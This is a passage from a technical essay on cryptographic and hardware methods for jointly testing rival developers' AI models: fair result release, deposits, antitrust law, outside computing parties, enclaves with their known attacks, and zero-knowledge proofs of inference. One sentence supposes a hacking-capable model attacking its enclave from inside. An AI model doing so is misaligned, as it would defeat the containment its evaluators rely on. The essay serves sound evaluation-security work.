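Their own method hides the moment at which the result appears. For a verdict of "above" or "below" the limit, a simple version works as follows:

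1. A preliminary run picks a secret round at random and prepares a row of verdicts for each firm. The verdicts before the secret round are coin tosses, and all those from the secret round onwards are real.
2. The firms reveal their rows to each other one verdict at a time. In each round, B helps A read its verdict first, and A then helps B read its own.
3. If one firm quits, the other keeps the last verdict it received.

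A might read "above, below, below, above" and then a long series of "above". After ten identical verdicts, A can be fairly sure that the secret round has passed, but by then B has the real verdict too. A can leave B without it only by quitting in exactly the secret round. With *k* possible results and *r* rounds, a lemma in the paper limits A's chance of doing so to *k*/*r*, or 1% for a two-way verdict and 200 rounds.

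This version has a weakness. If A quits early, B may be left with a coin toss and should treat it as unverified. Gordon and Katz's general protocol instead draws most of the false values by applying the calculation to random inputs, so that B ends up with something it could also have received from a trusted friend that A had given a false input. In a joint test, that would mean running a model for every false value, which is unaffordable. The general protocol also needs roughly *k*/*q*² rounds to limit the unfairness to *q*. For a limit of 1%, the rounds are:

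| Result | Possible values | Rounds with random false values | Rounds in the general protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below the limit | 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 21 | 2,100 | 210,000 |
| Number of correct answers out of 1,000 | 1,001 | About 100,000 | About 10 million |
| Right or wrong for each question | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Inside one building, where a round of two messages takes about 0.2 milliseconds, the firms could exchange 200 verdicts in 0.04 seconds and 100,000 in 20 seconds. This method therefore works very well for a one-bit verdict and acceptably for a full score, but not for a detailed list of answers. Gordon and Katz prove that for some functions with long inputs and outputs, no protocol can reduce the unfairness much below one half. Gradual release is better for long results, because a 128-bit key takes 128 exchanges however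 much data it unlocks.

*1/p-Secure Multiparty Computation without Honest Majority and the Best of Both Worlds*, by Beimel, Lindell and colleagues, extends partial fairness to more than two parties. Partial fairness also works well with deposits. If a quitter has only a 1% chance of being the only party to learn the verdict, a $50 million gain from doing so is worth $0.5 million on average, and a deposit slightly above that is enough to deter quitting if the quitter is certain to be identified. Partial fairness does nothing to deter a firm that already expects a bad score and quits before the exchange begins.

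### Contract rules and false blame

For such a firm, the contract can remove most of the benefit of stopping the run by treating it as the worst possible score. In the earlier example, A would then have to take extra precautions whether its model got 734 questions right or A stopped the run.

The rule must apply only to a party that the others have identified. If every abort counted as a failed test, B could delay A's release by unplugging its own server. A workable contract might distinguish three outcomes:

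| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A stopped the run | A's model counts as above the limit, and A loses its deposit |
| B stopped the run | B loses its deposit, and the firms repeat the test without B |
| Nobody can tell | The firms repeat the test with the same inputs, and nobody pays |

Before the first run, A would have to accept that a repeat without B may reveal how the model did on C's questions alone. The firms should also limit how many times they repeat a failed run before calling in an investigator. Otherwise, B could keep A waiting by causing one unexplained failure after another.

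B might also sabotage the run and try to frame A. Suppose a delay to A's model is worth $50 million to B and each firm has deposited $50 million. B gains $50 million if A is blamed and loses $50 million if B is blamed, so sabotage is profitable on average if B can shift the blame more than half the time. If B also receives A's forfeited deposit, its gain doubles and the threshold falls to a third. Forfeited starting deposits should therefore go to a fund that none of the firms controls. The firms could also require two independent kinds of evidence, such as signed messages and the building's power records, before anyone forfeits money.

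American courts may not enforce a large deposit, because they can reject an agreed payment that is far above any reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. They could, for example, reject a deposit that the firms set at $100 million because they expect to catch only half of all quitters.

### Competition law

Such a contract is also an agreement between competitors about products they haven't released. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and in September 2026 AI companies began to disagree publicly about what it allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then quoted both statements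 in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege a coordinated slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The complaint relies on public statements, and a court may not agree with it.

Several people think existing law is adequate for cooperation on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety and cited the airline industry as a precedent. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the lawyer Miller, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI &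 Antitrust* (2026) discussed whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

Others distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

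Some proposed changes to the law are narrower than others. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the exemption had become part of the annual defence bill, but that no proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. The exemption would fit a joint test of hacking or virology skills quite well, but would not obviously cover a ranking of programming skill or an agreement to delay a release.

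Amodei was talking about the pace of development and Lehane about safety work, so the two sides are partly discussing different conduct. A joint test can involve both. Measuring a model together and releasing one bit is probably easier to defend, because it gives competitors little commercial information. A rule that a model above the limit must wait 30 days restricts what a competitor may sell, which is much closer to the conduct challenged in the lawsuit. Counting an abort as a failed test has the same problem if it triggers the same delay.

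The firms could reduce the legal risk by limiting their contract to the test and the deposits, and letting each developer decide how to respond to a bad score or an abort. A could then promise its customers or a regulator that it would take precautions if the score exceeded the limit. But B and C would have no contractual right to enforce that promise, and A might weaken it after seeing the score.

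## Adding outside parties so that no developer can withhold the result

Deposits and contracts penalize a developer that stops the run, but they don't produce the missing score. To get the score anyway, the developers can bring in parties that have no model of their own, such as government institutes, evaluation companies or universities. They can do part of the computation, so that the run continues after a developer leaves, or they can control who reads the result first.

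### Two developers and three outsiders

Suppose A supplies its model, B supplies its test, and the outsiders X, Y and Z supply nothing. The five split every secret number so that any three pieces rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. They use a parabola instead of the straight line in the three-firm example, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

To hide a weight of 7, A might choose the curve 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² and give A, B, X, Y and Z its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. In a real protocol, A would pick the 3 and the 2 at random from a huge range and keep only remainders after division by a fixed number. If A and B both drop out, X, Y and Z can still calculate 10 × 34 − 15 × 51 + 6 × 72 = 7. In a joint test, they would keep computing on their pieces and reconstruct only the score.

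Once A has entered its weights, it can no longer hide a bad score by leaving. It would need the help of two outsiders, or of B and one outsider:

| Who works together | Number of such coalitions | Can they block the score? | Whose secrets can they read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two parties | 15 | No | Only their own |
| A, B and one outsider | 3 | Yes | A's and B's |
| A and two outsiders | 3 | Yes | B's test |
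| B and two outsiders | 3 | Yes | A's weights |
| X, Y and Z | 1 | Yes | A's weights and B's test |

Every larger coalition contains one of these groups of three. Four of the ten groups could take A's weights without its consent. A group of three may also be able to falsify the score. Ishai and colleagues point out, in their paper on combining privacy with guaranteed delivery, that an honest-majority protocol loses all its security when the majority is dishonest. If the outsiders keep their pieces, three parties could combine them years after the run, so A again depends on promises to delete data, though at least three parties would now have to break those promises.

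Adding outsiders nonetheless makes an honest majority much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer cheats with a probability of 20% and each outsider with a probability of 5%, independently. With two developers, there is a 36% chance that at least one cheats, which is enough to lose the guarantee. With three developers, the chance that two or more cheat is 10%. With two developers and three outsiders, the chance that three or more cheat is 0.8%.

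### How much secrecy and delivery a protocol can combine

A would like the run to finish if one or two parties cheat, and its weights to stay secret even if all four others do. Ishai, Katz, Kushilevitz, Lindell and Petrank (2011), in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation*, proved that no protocol can offer this for every computation. Let *s* be the number of cheats that cannot stop the run, and *t* the number that cannot break the secrecy of the inputs. If *s* is less than half of the *n* parties, a protocol with both guarantees exists for every computation when

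*s* + *t* < *n*.

When *s* + *t* is equal to *n* or larger, there are computations for which no protocol can give both.

With five parties, *s* and *t* can add up to at most four. The firms choose between them by setting the number of pieces that it takes to rebuild a secret. The last two columns use the invented probabilities from above:

| Pieces needed | Cheats that cannot stop the run | Cheats that cannot read the secrets | Chance that enough parties cheat to block the score | Chance that enough of the others cheat to read A's weights |
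|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 9% | 0.0025% |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 45% | None |

If four pieces are required, B would need the help of all three outsiders to steal the weights, but A would need only one partner to suppress the score. That may be a reasonable compromise for A's most valuable model. B might prefer to require three pieces, because it fears a blocked score.

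The limit is easiest to see when the parties store secrets between runs. The firms could save money by keeping A's checked weights in pieces for later tests. But if no four of the five parties can read the weights together, any one of them can make the stored pieces useless by withholding its own. A could therefore destroy the stored copy at any time and refuse to enter the weights again.

For a single run there is a partial way around the limit. Ishai and colleagues describe a protocol in two stages:

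1. The parties run a protocol that keeps the inputs secret from any number of cheats. It produces the score in five signed pieces, any three of which are enough to read it.
2. If that run finishes, the parties exchange their pieces. If somebody stops it, they start again with an honest-majority protocol.

This guarantees that the score is delivered even if any two parties are malicious. It also keeps A's weights secret from all four others if they only pool what they have seen, because the second stage then never runs. However, three malicious parties can stop the first stage, and A then has to split its weights in a way that lets the same three read them. If A may refuse the second stage, it can block the score again.

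### What honest outsiders may learn

An outsider who follows the protocol can still end up with A's weights. Suppose B and X cheat in the run with three pieces, and both send their pieces to Y. Y has done nothing wrong but now has enough to read the model. The usual definition of security doesn't count this as a breach, because it assumes that an honest party ignores messages it should not have received. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, in *MPC with Friends and Foes*, propose a stricter definition that also protects secrets from honest but curious parties. If *t* is now the number of malicious parties, *h* the number of curious ones who may pool what they learn, and *m* the total, they prove that every computation can have guaranteed delivery under this definition if and only if

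2*t* + *h* < *m*.

Five parties can therefore withstand one cheat and two curious parties, or two cheats if nobody else is curious. The developers need a fourth outsider to withstand two cheats and one curious party.

Many existing protocols for small groups are worse than this. According to *Attaining GOD Beyond Honest Majority With Friends and Foes*, by Hegde, Koti and colleagues, when the parties in these protocols detect cheating, they identify one party as honest and send it all the inputs unencrypted. ("GOD" is short for guaranteed output delivery.) In a joint test, B could make A hand its whole model to X by sending a single false message. A would never agree to that, even if X were honest.

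In *Fantastic Four*, Dalskov, Escudero and Keller designed a protocol for four parties that finishes without giving the data to any one of them. But in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) found that Fantastic Four and three similar protocols were insecure. To save time, these protocols postpone many consistency checks and do them together. A cheating party can introduce errors so that the failed check itself reveals secrets, just before the honest parties stop. Brüggemann and Schneider also published fixes, but the firms should pay for an independent review of any protocol before they entrust a frontier model to it.

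Honest-majority protocols can be much cheaper to run. Hegde and colleagues compare how many 64-bit numbers four parties send for one multiplication:

| Protocol | Preparation | During the run | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASCOT | 7,713 | 12 | Security with abort, with a dishonest majority |
| Tetrad | 2 | 3 | Delivery with one cheat, using a party that sees the inputs |
| Fantastic Four | None | 6 | Delivery with one cheat, without such a party |
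| QuadSquad | 3,110 | 7 | Delivery with one cheat, and secrecy from one curious party |

The saving for a language model would be smaller than the table suggests, because the firms can prepare triples for whole matrices at once. Protection from curious outsiders also reduces the saving. Tetrad and Fantastic Four send less than 0.1% as many numbers as MASCOT in total, but Hegde and colleagues' QuadSquad sends about 40% as many. QuadSquad also relies on unproved mathematical assumptions, because it needs oblivious transfer. Hegde and colleagues prove that oblivious transfer is unavoidable when *m* is at most 2*t* + 2*h*. With five parties, that condition doesn't hold if A wants protection from one cheat and one curious party, but it does if A wants protection from one cheat and two curious parties.

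### An outsider on standby

An outsider can also help without doing much of the computing. In the system by Wang and colleagues, the computing parties use a protocol designed for a dishonest majority. Each party holds encrypted copies of the others' pieces, and an outsider keeps the keys. When somebody accuses a party of cheating, the outsider checks the accusation against that party's commitments. If the accusation is true, the outsider publishes that party's key, and the others recover the missing pieces and continue without restarting.

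This works for up to *n* − 2 cheaters among *n* computing parties, so it doesn't help if A and B are the only two. If A left and the outsider opened A's pieces, B would have every piece of A's weights. With C as a third computing party, the run could continue if one party left. But if A's server broke and the outsider treated this as cheating, B would need only C's pieces to recover A's weights. The system also assumes that the outsider follows the protocol and doesn't work with any of the cheaters.

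### Locking the score

The outsider's job can be smaller still if its only purpose is to stop a developer from reading the score first. The firms could lock the result like this:

1. Before the run, institute X creates a pair of keys, publishes the one that encrypts and keeps the one that decrypts.
2. The protocol encrypts and signs the score before releasing it, so A and B receive only a locked copy.
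3. Both post their copies on the public bulletin board. One valid copy is enough.
4. X decrypts the copy on the board and publishes the score to everyone at once.

A may still receive its encrypted copy first and quit, but the copy looks the same whether the model got 734 questions right or 534, so A's decision can't depend on the score. The protocol can also hide the score from X by adding a random number that only A and B know. The firms could have X publish the decryption key at a fixed time after the run's deadline, such as noon on Friday for a Thursday deadline, so that X doesn't have to judge whether the run is over.

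A simpler version needs no lock. As Ishai and colleagues note, a protocol can ensure that unless one particular party is corrupted, no side can learn the result alone. The firms can give that role to X, who receives the last pieces before anyone else and then announces the score. They can also agree that only X ever receives the score. However, cryptographers have proved that for some computations, no protocol can guarantee delivery without an honest majority, even when only one party receives the output. The recipient can work with a party that quits partway through, and together they can learn the results for two different inputs.

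This protection fails if X helps a developer. If X gives A the key early, A can read its copy and then decide whether B gets one. Ishai, Patra and colleagues prove in *Fully-Secure MPC with Minimal Trust* that fairness is impossible for some computations when the outsider shares what it sees with a cheating majority, even if the outsider follows every instruction correctly and no matter how much of the work it does. The firms can reduce the risk by splitting the key among five institutes, any three of which can decrypt the score together. A would then need help from three institutes to read the score early, and the score would be lost only if three refused to decrypt it.

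### Developers that can predict the score

A lock removes only the aborts that depend on seeing the result. In the earlier example of 100 models, the owners of five of the 20 dangerous models thought their models were harmless. Those owners would have quit after reading the score, but with a lock they have no reason to quit, so the test would expose nearly all five models. Only accidents would end a run, so an abort would raise little suspicion. The model involved would have about a 6% chance of being dangerous (5 of the 85 models entered) instead of 56%.

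The 15 owners who already know that their models are dangerous would still refuse to start, and others might join them. For example, the developer that expects 590 correct answers has a 40% chance of reaching the limit of 600, which would cost it $600 million. If it can quit after seeing the score, it risks little by starting. With a lock, the expected cost of a bad score is $240 million, so the developer will start only if a good score is worth more than $400 million to it. A lock thus turns some aborts into refusals, which is still an improvement because refusals do less harm.

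A may also learn to predict the score during the run. In a 24-day test, A's staff could find on day 20 that the model does very well on similar questions, and A could then stop the run without opening the locked copy. Outside computing parties solve this problem because they can finish without A. Ideally, the firms should use them together with a lock. Neither the lock nor the outside parties can make A enter its model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that all the cryptographic methods it covers require the provider to run the protocol.

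### Who could take part

Developers already work with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and listed expertise and independence among its requirements. For example, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates.

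Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that critics doubt whether evaluators are independent enough and question their science. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk.

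Some of these worries matter less in a joint run. An outside computing party handles random-looking pieces and gives no opinion on the model, so it cannot flatter A in a report to secure a future contract. It can do harm only by cheating in the protocol or by passing its pieces to someone else. The outsiders' independence from one another matters more. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and finds the same names recurring across several of them. One METR board member, for instance, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Such links don't show that anyone would collude. But if a single cause, such as pressure from a common funder, had a 5% chance of corrupting X, Y and Z together, the chance of losing A's weights in the run with three pieces would rise from 0.16%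 to 5%.

The Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. This gap would be serious in a joint run, because if B controlled X, it would hold two pieces and need only one more.

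Government institutes have fewer commercial ties but answer to governments. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A foreign developer would have reason to worry about where its pieces might go. The firms can allow for this by limiting how many parties any one government could pressure. If A is American and B is Chinese, they could choose one outsider from the United States, one from China and one from a third country. Each of the two governments could then pressure at most two of the five parties, which is too few to read or block anything when three pieces are needed.

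Every outsider also needs good security and a lot of equipment. If the protocol uses 64-bit numbers, each outsider's pieces of a model with 405 billion weights take up about 3.2 terabytes. A thief who steals one outsider's pieces learns nothing from them, so a university with ordinary defences is a safer choice than it would be if it held the whole model. But if three universities run the same software, an attacker could use the same flaw to break into all of them.

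If the loss test needed as many servers per party as estimated earlier, each outsider would need 100 servers for 24 days, at a cost of about $1.7 million. Most universities would have to rent them, and if all three outsiders rented from the same cloud company, that company might be able to read all three sets of pieces. Some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. An institution that can't provide its own servers could still hold part of the key to a locked score, which requires one well-guarded computer.

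## Comparing MPC with enclaves, proofs and a trusted evaluator

Outside parties make an MPC run harder to stop, but the run still takes thousands of times more computing than an ordinary test. Three other methods take much less computing and can also produce a score that rivals can believe. Developers can test the model in an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The model's developer can run the test alone and publish a zero-knowledge proof of the score. An evaluator whom everyone trusts can examine the model directly. In all three cases somebody can still block the result, though not always the same party as in an MPC run.

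### How an enclave test works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip seals an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

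Before A sends its weights, it needs to know which program will receive them. The chip supplies this information in an attestation report, a signed list of hashes that covers every layer of software in the enclave. A test of A's model on B's questions would go like this:

1. One of the firms, or a cloud company, starts an enclave with a program whose source code both firms have read.
2. Each firm sends the enclave a new random number and receives an attestation report that includes it. This prevents the host from passing off an old report.
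3. Each firm builds the program from the source code on its own computers and compares the hashes with those in the report.
4. If they match, A sends its weights and B sends its questions. They encrypt both with a key that the enclave created at startup and listed in the report, so no other machine can open them.
5. The enclave runs the model, grades the answers, releases the agreed output and shuts down.

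Step 3 works only if the same source code always produces the same file, which many ordinary build tools don't ensure. The firms also can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because the manufacturers keep them secret.

A may not want B to read all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues suggest that A black out the sensitive parts and a tool check that the hidden code calls only approved functions. B then knows that the hidden code can multiply matrices but cannot open a network connection. A could still design a model whose score reveals something about the questions, so the firms need the same limits on output and on repeated runs as with MPC.

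The processor works on ordinary numbers inside the enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, so a one-hour test would take at most about three minutes longer. Checking a trillion 8-bit weights against A's commitment, which could take four days under MPC, would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. It would also be practical for B to train a temporary copy of the model on worked solutions to bring out hidden skills. An enclave can also contain a simulated company network for the model to attack, which makes agent tasks possible without either firm seeing the commands.

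### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has organised two pilots of this kind. Both used sealed hardware enclaves rather than MPC, but enclaves can serve the same purpose.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first, a 2024 rehearsal in which staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) connected their systems to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. Each side first published a mock version of its data so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The transfer, the computation and the delivery of the result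 took 71 seconds, or 4% of that time, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a joint computation, but neither had a real secret at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not meet its main goal for that reason.

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google has not released. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's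 AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure. AVERI's staff received much more than a score, because they decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand. Grading by hand avoids the hidden grading mistakes that might occur in an MPC run, but a competitor in AVERI's place would have received answers it could use to distill the model.

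According to Isaac and colleagues, Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report qualifies this. Google's engineers could not rewrite all of the model's code with open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. Google was therefore the developer under test, the host and the verifier. AVERI had considerably more protection than a promise to delete logs would have given it, but it still depended on Google's good faith, so rivals would want a host that none of them owns.

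The pilot also did not reach the scale of a frontier model. A model with 405 billion 8-bit weights needs at least six processors of the kind Google used, and a larger model would need a cluster of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step.

### Broken seals and the off switch

Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. Trask and colleagues mention attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, recover data left in a processor's internal buffers, or deliberately cause errors. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but clusters of processors could introduce new ones, because the timing of messages between processors may reveal details of the model's design.

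A host with physical access to the machine is an especially serious threat. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys from up-to-date server hardware. A host with a stolen key could run a program that copied the weights while signing a report for the agreed program, and the hashes A compares would still match. Breaking the signature scheme would have the same effect. Intel signs its reports using a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Filippo Valsorda suspects, though this is unconfirmed, that such curves are weaker than cryptographers thought.

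A broken enclave can expose everything at once because it holds the whole model in readable form. Under MPC, B's machines only ever hold pieces of the weights, so a flaw in B's processor would not be enough to reveal the weights. Trask and colleagues say an enclave protects the user unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. Relying on that may be reasonable for a small commercial model, but it is much riskier for an unreleased frontier model that several governments would like to steal.

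A model that is good at hacking may also attack the enclave from inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that the machine would halt if a model altered its surroundings, because the hashes would no longer match. But the chip measures each layer of software only as it loads, so the firms would need another way to detect later changes.

The host can turn off the machine even if the enclave is perfectly sealed. In the procedure of Trask and colleagues, this is the only privilege the host keeps. The host usually controls the network cable as well. Suppose B hosts and the enclave sends the score to both firms in encrypted messages. B can let its own message through, read the score and block the message to A. An ordinary enclave test therefore offers no more than security with abort, like an MPC run without an honest majority. But fewer parties can stop an enclave run halfway, because A can't interrupt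 a machine in B's building once A has sent its weights.

### Fairness from sealed hardware and a public record

Cryptographers have found ways to use enclaves to prevent such one-sided results. Cleve's theorem applies to parties that can only exchange messages. An enclave adds a device in B's building that runs a program B cannot change and can hold the score without showing it to B.

Rafael Pass, Elaine Shi and Florian Tramèr proved in 2017 that fair computation remains impossible in general if the enclaves have no reliable clocks. B controls every message to and from its enclave, and without a clock the enclave's program can't distinguish a cut connection from a slow one. Two parties can compute anything fairly if both have enclaves with clocks that their owners can't change. If only one party has such an enclave, fair computation is again impossible in general.

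Their method uses a shrinking delay. Suppose A's and B's enclaves both hold the score and will release it in 1,024 hours. The enclaves then exchange messages that halve the delay, and after ten halvings both firms can read the score in an hour. If B cuts the connection just after its own delay falls to 256 hours, A's is still 512. A gets the score later than B, but never has to wait more than twice as long. B gains nothing by unplugging its own enclave, because that destroys only B's copy of the score.

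A second approach replaces the clocks with a public record. Arka Rai Choudhuri, Matthew Green, Abhishek Jain, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Ian Miers showed in 2017 that a bulletin board with unforgeable entries, such as a blockchain, is enough to make a computation fair when the parties also have enclaves. (They gave a version without enclaves too, but it needs a form of encryption that is still impractical.) For a joint test, the idea could work like this:

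1. The test program encrypts the score and sends a copy to a small enclave at each firm.
2. Each firm chooses a random code. The enclaves will show the score only in return for proof that both codes appeared on the board before noon on Friday.
3. A posts its code, and B posts its own.
4. Each firm gives its enclave the proof from the board and reads the score.

If B refuses to post its code, its own enclave never shows the score. Once B posts it, A can collect the same proof from the board, even if A's direct connection to B is cut. Either firm can still prevent the release, but only before it has seen the result.

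These small enclaves need to protect only the score, so the firms could run the model under MPC and keep the weights out of enclaves. The enclaves would handle only the last step, replacing the outside institute that held the key in the earlier scheme. If B broke its own enclave, it would learn the score early, but that would not help it obtain A's weights. The board also needs protection, because anyone who could forge an entry could read the score on their own.

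Enclaves can also use a public record to count runs. An enclave may lose its memory of earlier runs when it restarts, so a dishonest host could restart it to repeat a test beyond the agreed limit. Kaptchuk, Green and Miers proposed in 2019 that enclaves store evidence of their past steps on a public ledger and refuse to continue from an outdated state.

This research solves the problem of one-sided knowledge quite well. However, the computing time is still lost when B stops the run on day 20, and A can refuse to take part if it expects a bad score.

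### Proving a score without a partner

With a zero-knowledge proof, A runs the test by itself, and no rival has to remain connected for the run to finish. A publishes its score of 734 with a proof of three statements:

- The weights are the ones to which A committed before the test.
- Those weights, with the agreed settings and random numbers, produce a particular set of answers to the agreed questions.
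- The agreed grading program gives those answers 734 points.

B can check the proof without seeing the weights or the answers. The method is practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. For example, suppose A claims to have multiplied two matrices correctly:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |
| *X* | 1, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Claimed product *P* | 4, 13 | 11, 27 |

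A checker picks a random pair of numbers, say *r* = (3, 7), and multiplies it by *X*, which gives (38, 27). Multiplying that by *W* gives (103, 222). The claimed product times *r* should give the same pair, and it does: 4 × 3 + 13 × 7 = 103 and 11 × 3 + 27 × 7 = 222. If A had written 28 instead of 27, the last number would have been 229. For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, computing the product by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and this check takes about 50 million.

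Many proof systems extend this idea to whole computations and to data that the checker may not see. A must not know *r* before it has fixed the product, or it could choose a false product that passes. In an interactive proof, B chooses *r* after A has committed, so B can stall the proof by sending nothing. Modern systems instead derive *r* from a hash of A's commitments, which A cannot usefully control. A can then produce the entire proof without a rival being able to block it, and anyone can check it later.

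Proofs of this kind were too slow for large models until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) reports that existing systems needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposes a lighter check based on sampling. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model on one processor core, with no description of the experiment.

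On 2 November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation.

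At 110 tokens per second, and with one processor costing $3.75 an hour (an eighth of the server price assumed for MPC), the three workloads would cost roughly this much to prove:

| Workload | Time on one processor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on 1 million tokens | 2.5 hours | $9 |
| 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens | 5 hours | $19 |
| 100 agent tasks of 5 million tokens | 53 days | $4,700 |

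Proving a frontier model's answers might cost 10 or 100 times more than the table indicates, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token and long agent tasks need extra attention work. Even then, a proof would be cheap compared with the MPC estimates for rivals, which ranged from $3.4 million to $65 billion. A could also run the model at normal speed first and divide the proving among many processors afterwards, because all the answers would already exist.

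The test does not stay secret, because A has to read the questions to run its model on them. B can reveal them after A has committed to its weights, which prevents A from training on them for that test, but they cannot be reused once A has seen them. For many subjects this may be an acceptable loss. If experts charged $200 for each question, 1,000 new ones would cost $200,000, much less than hiding the old ones with MPC. The loss is less acceptable if suitable questions are scarce, or if the test contains dangerous knowledge that A lacks.

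Proofs work especially well for checking a score that A has already reported on a test it holds. B has no secret in this case, and with a proof it doesn't have to take part in the computation. A could keep the questions hidden from B if an auditor had approved the committed test. The proof would not show that A had kept the test out of its training data, or that the model had performed as well as it could.

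FlashProve could also help detect a developer that tests one model and deploys another. Customers could pick some of their ordinary responses at random and ask A to prove that they came from the tested weights. If A had substituted another model for 1% of its responses, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it. At the overhead Pogorelec reports, proving one response in a thousand would increase A's computing by about 7% to 10%.

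A developer can still see its score and then refuse to publish its proof, but its silence would reveal much more than silence after an aborted joint run. Suppose B posts its questions on the public board and A has a week to answer with a proof. A could repeat the five-hour job 33 times in that week, so a broken server would be a poor excuse, and B would have no further role through which to sabotage A. In the earlier model of silence, the owners of the most dangerous third of the models could hide when 24% of runs failed for innocent reasons. If that share fell to 0.01%, only the owners of the most dangerous 1% could.

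A might say instead that the score is commercially sensitive. The firms can weaken this excuse by asking A to prove only that its score is below 600. A has a better excuse in an agent task if B runs the simulated network, because B could switch the network off halfway.

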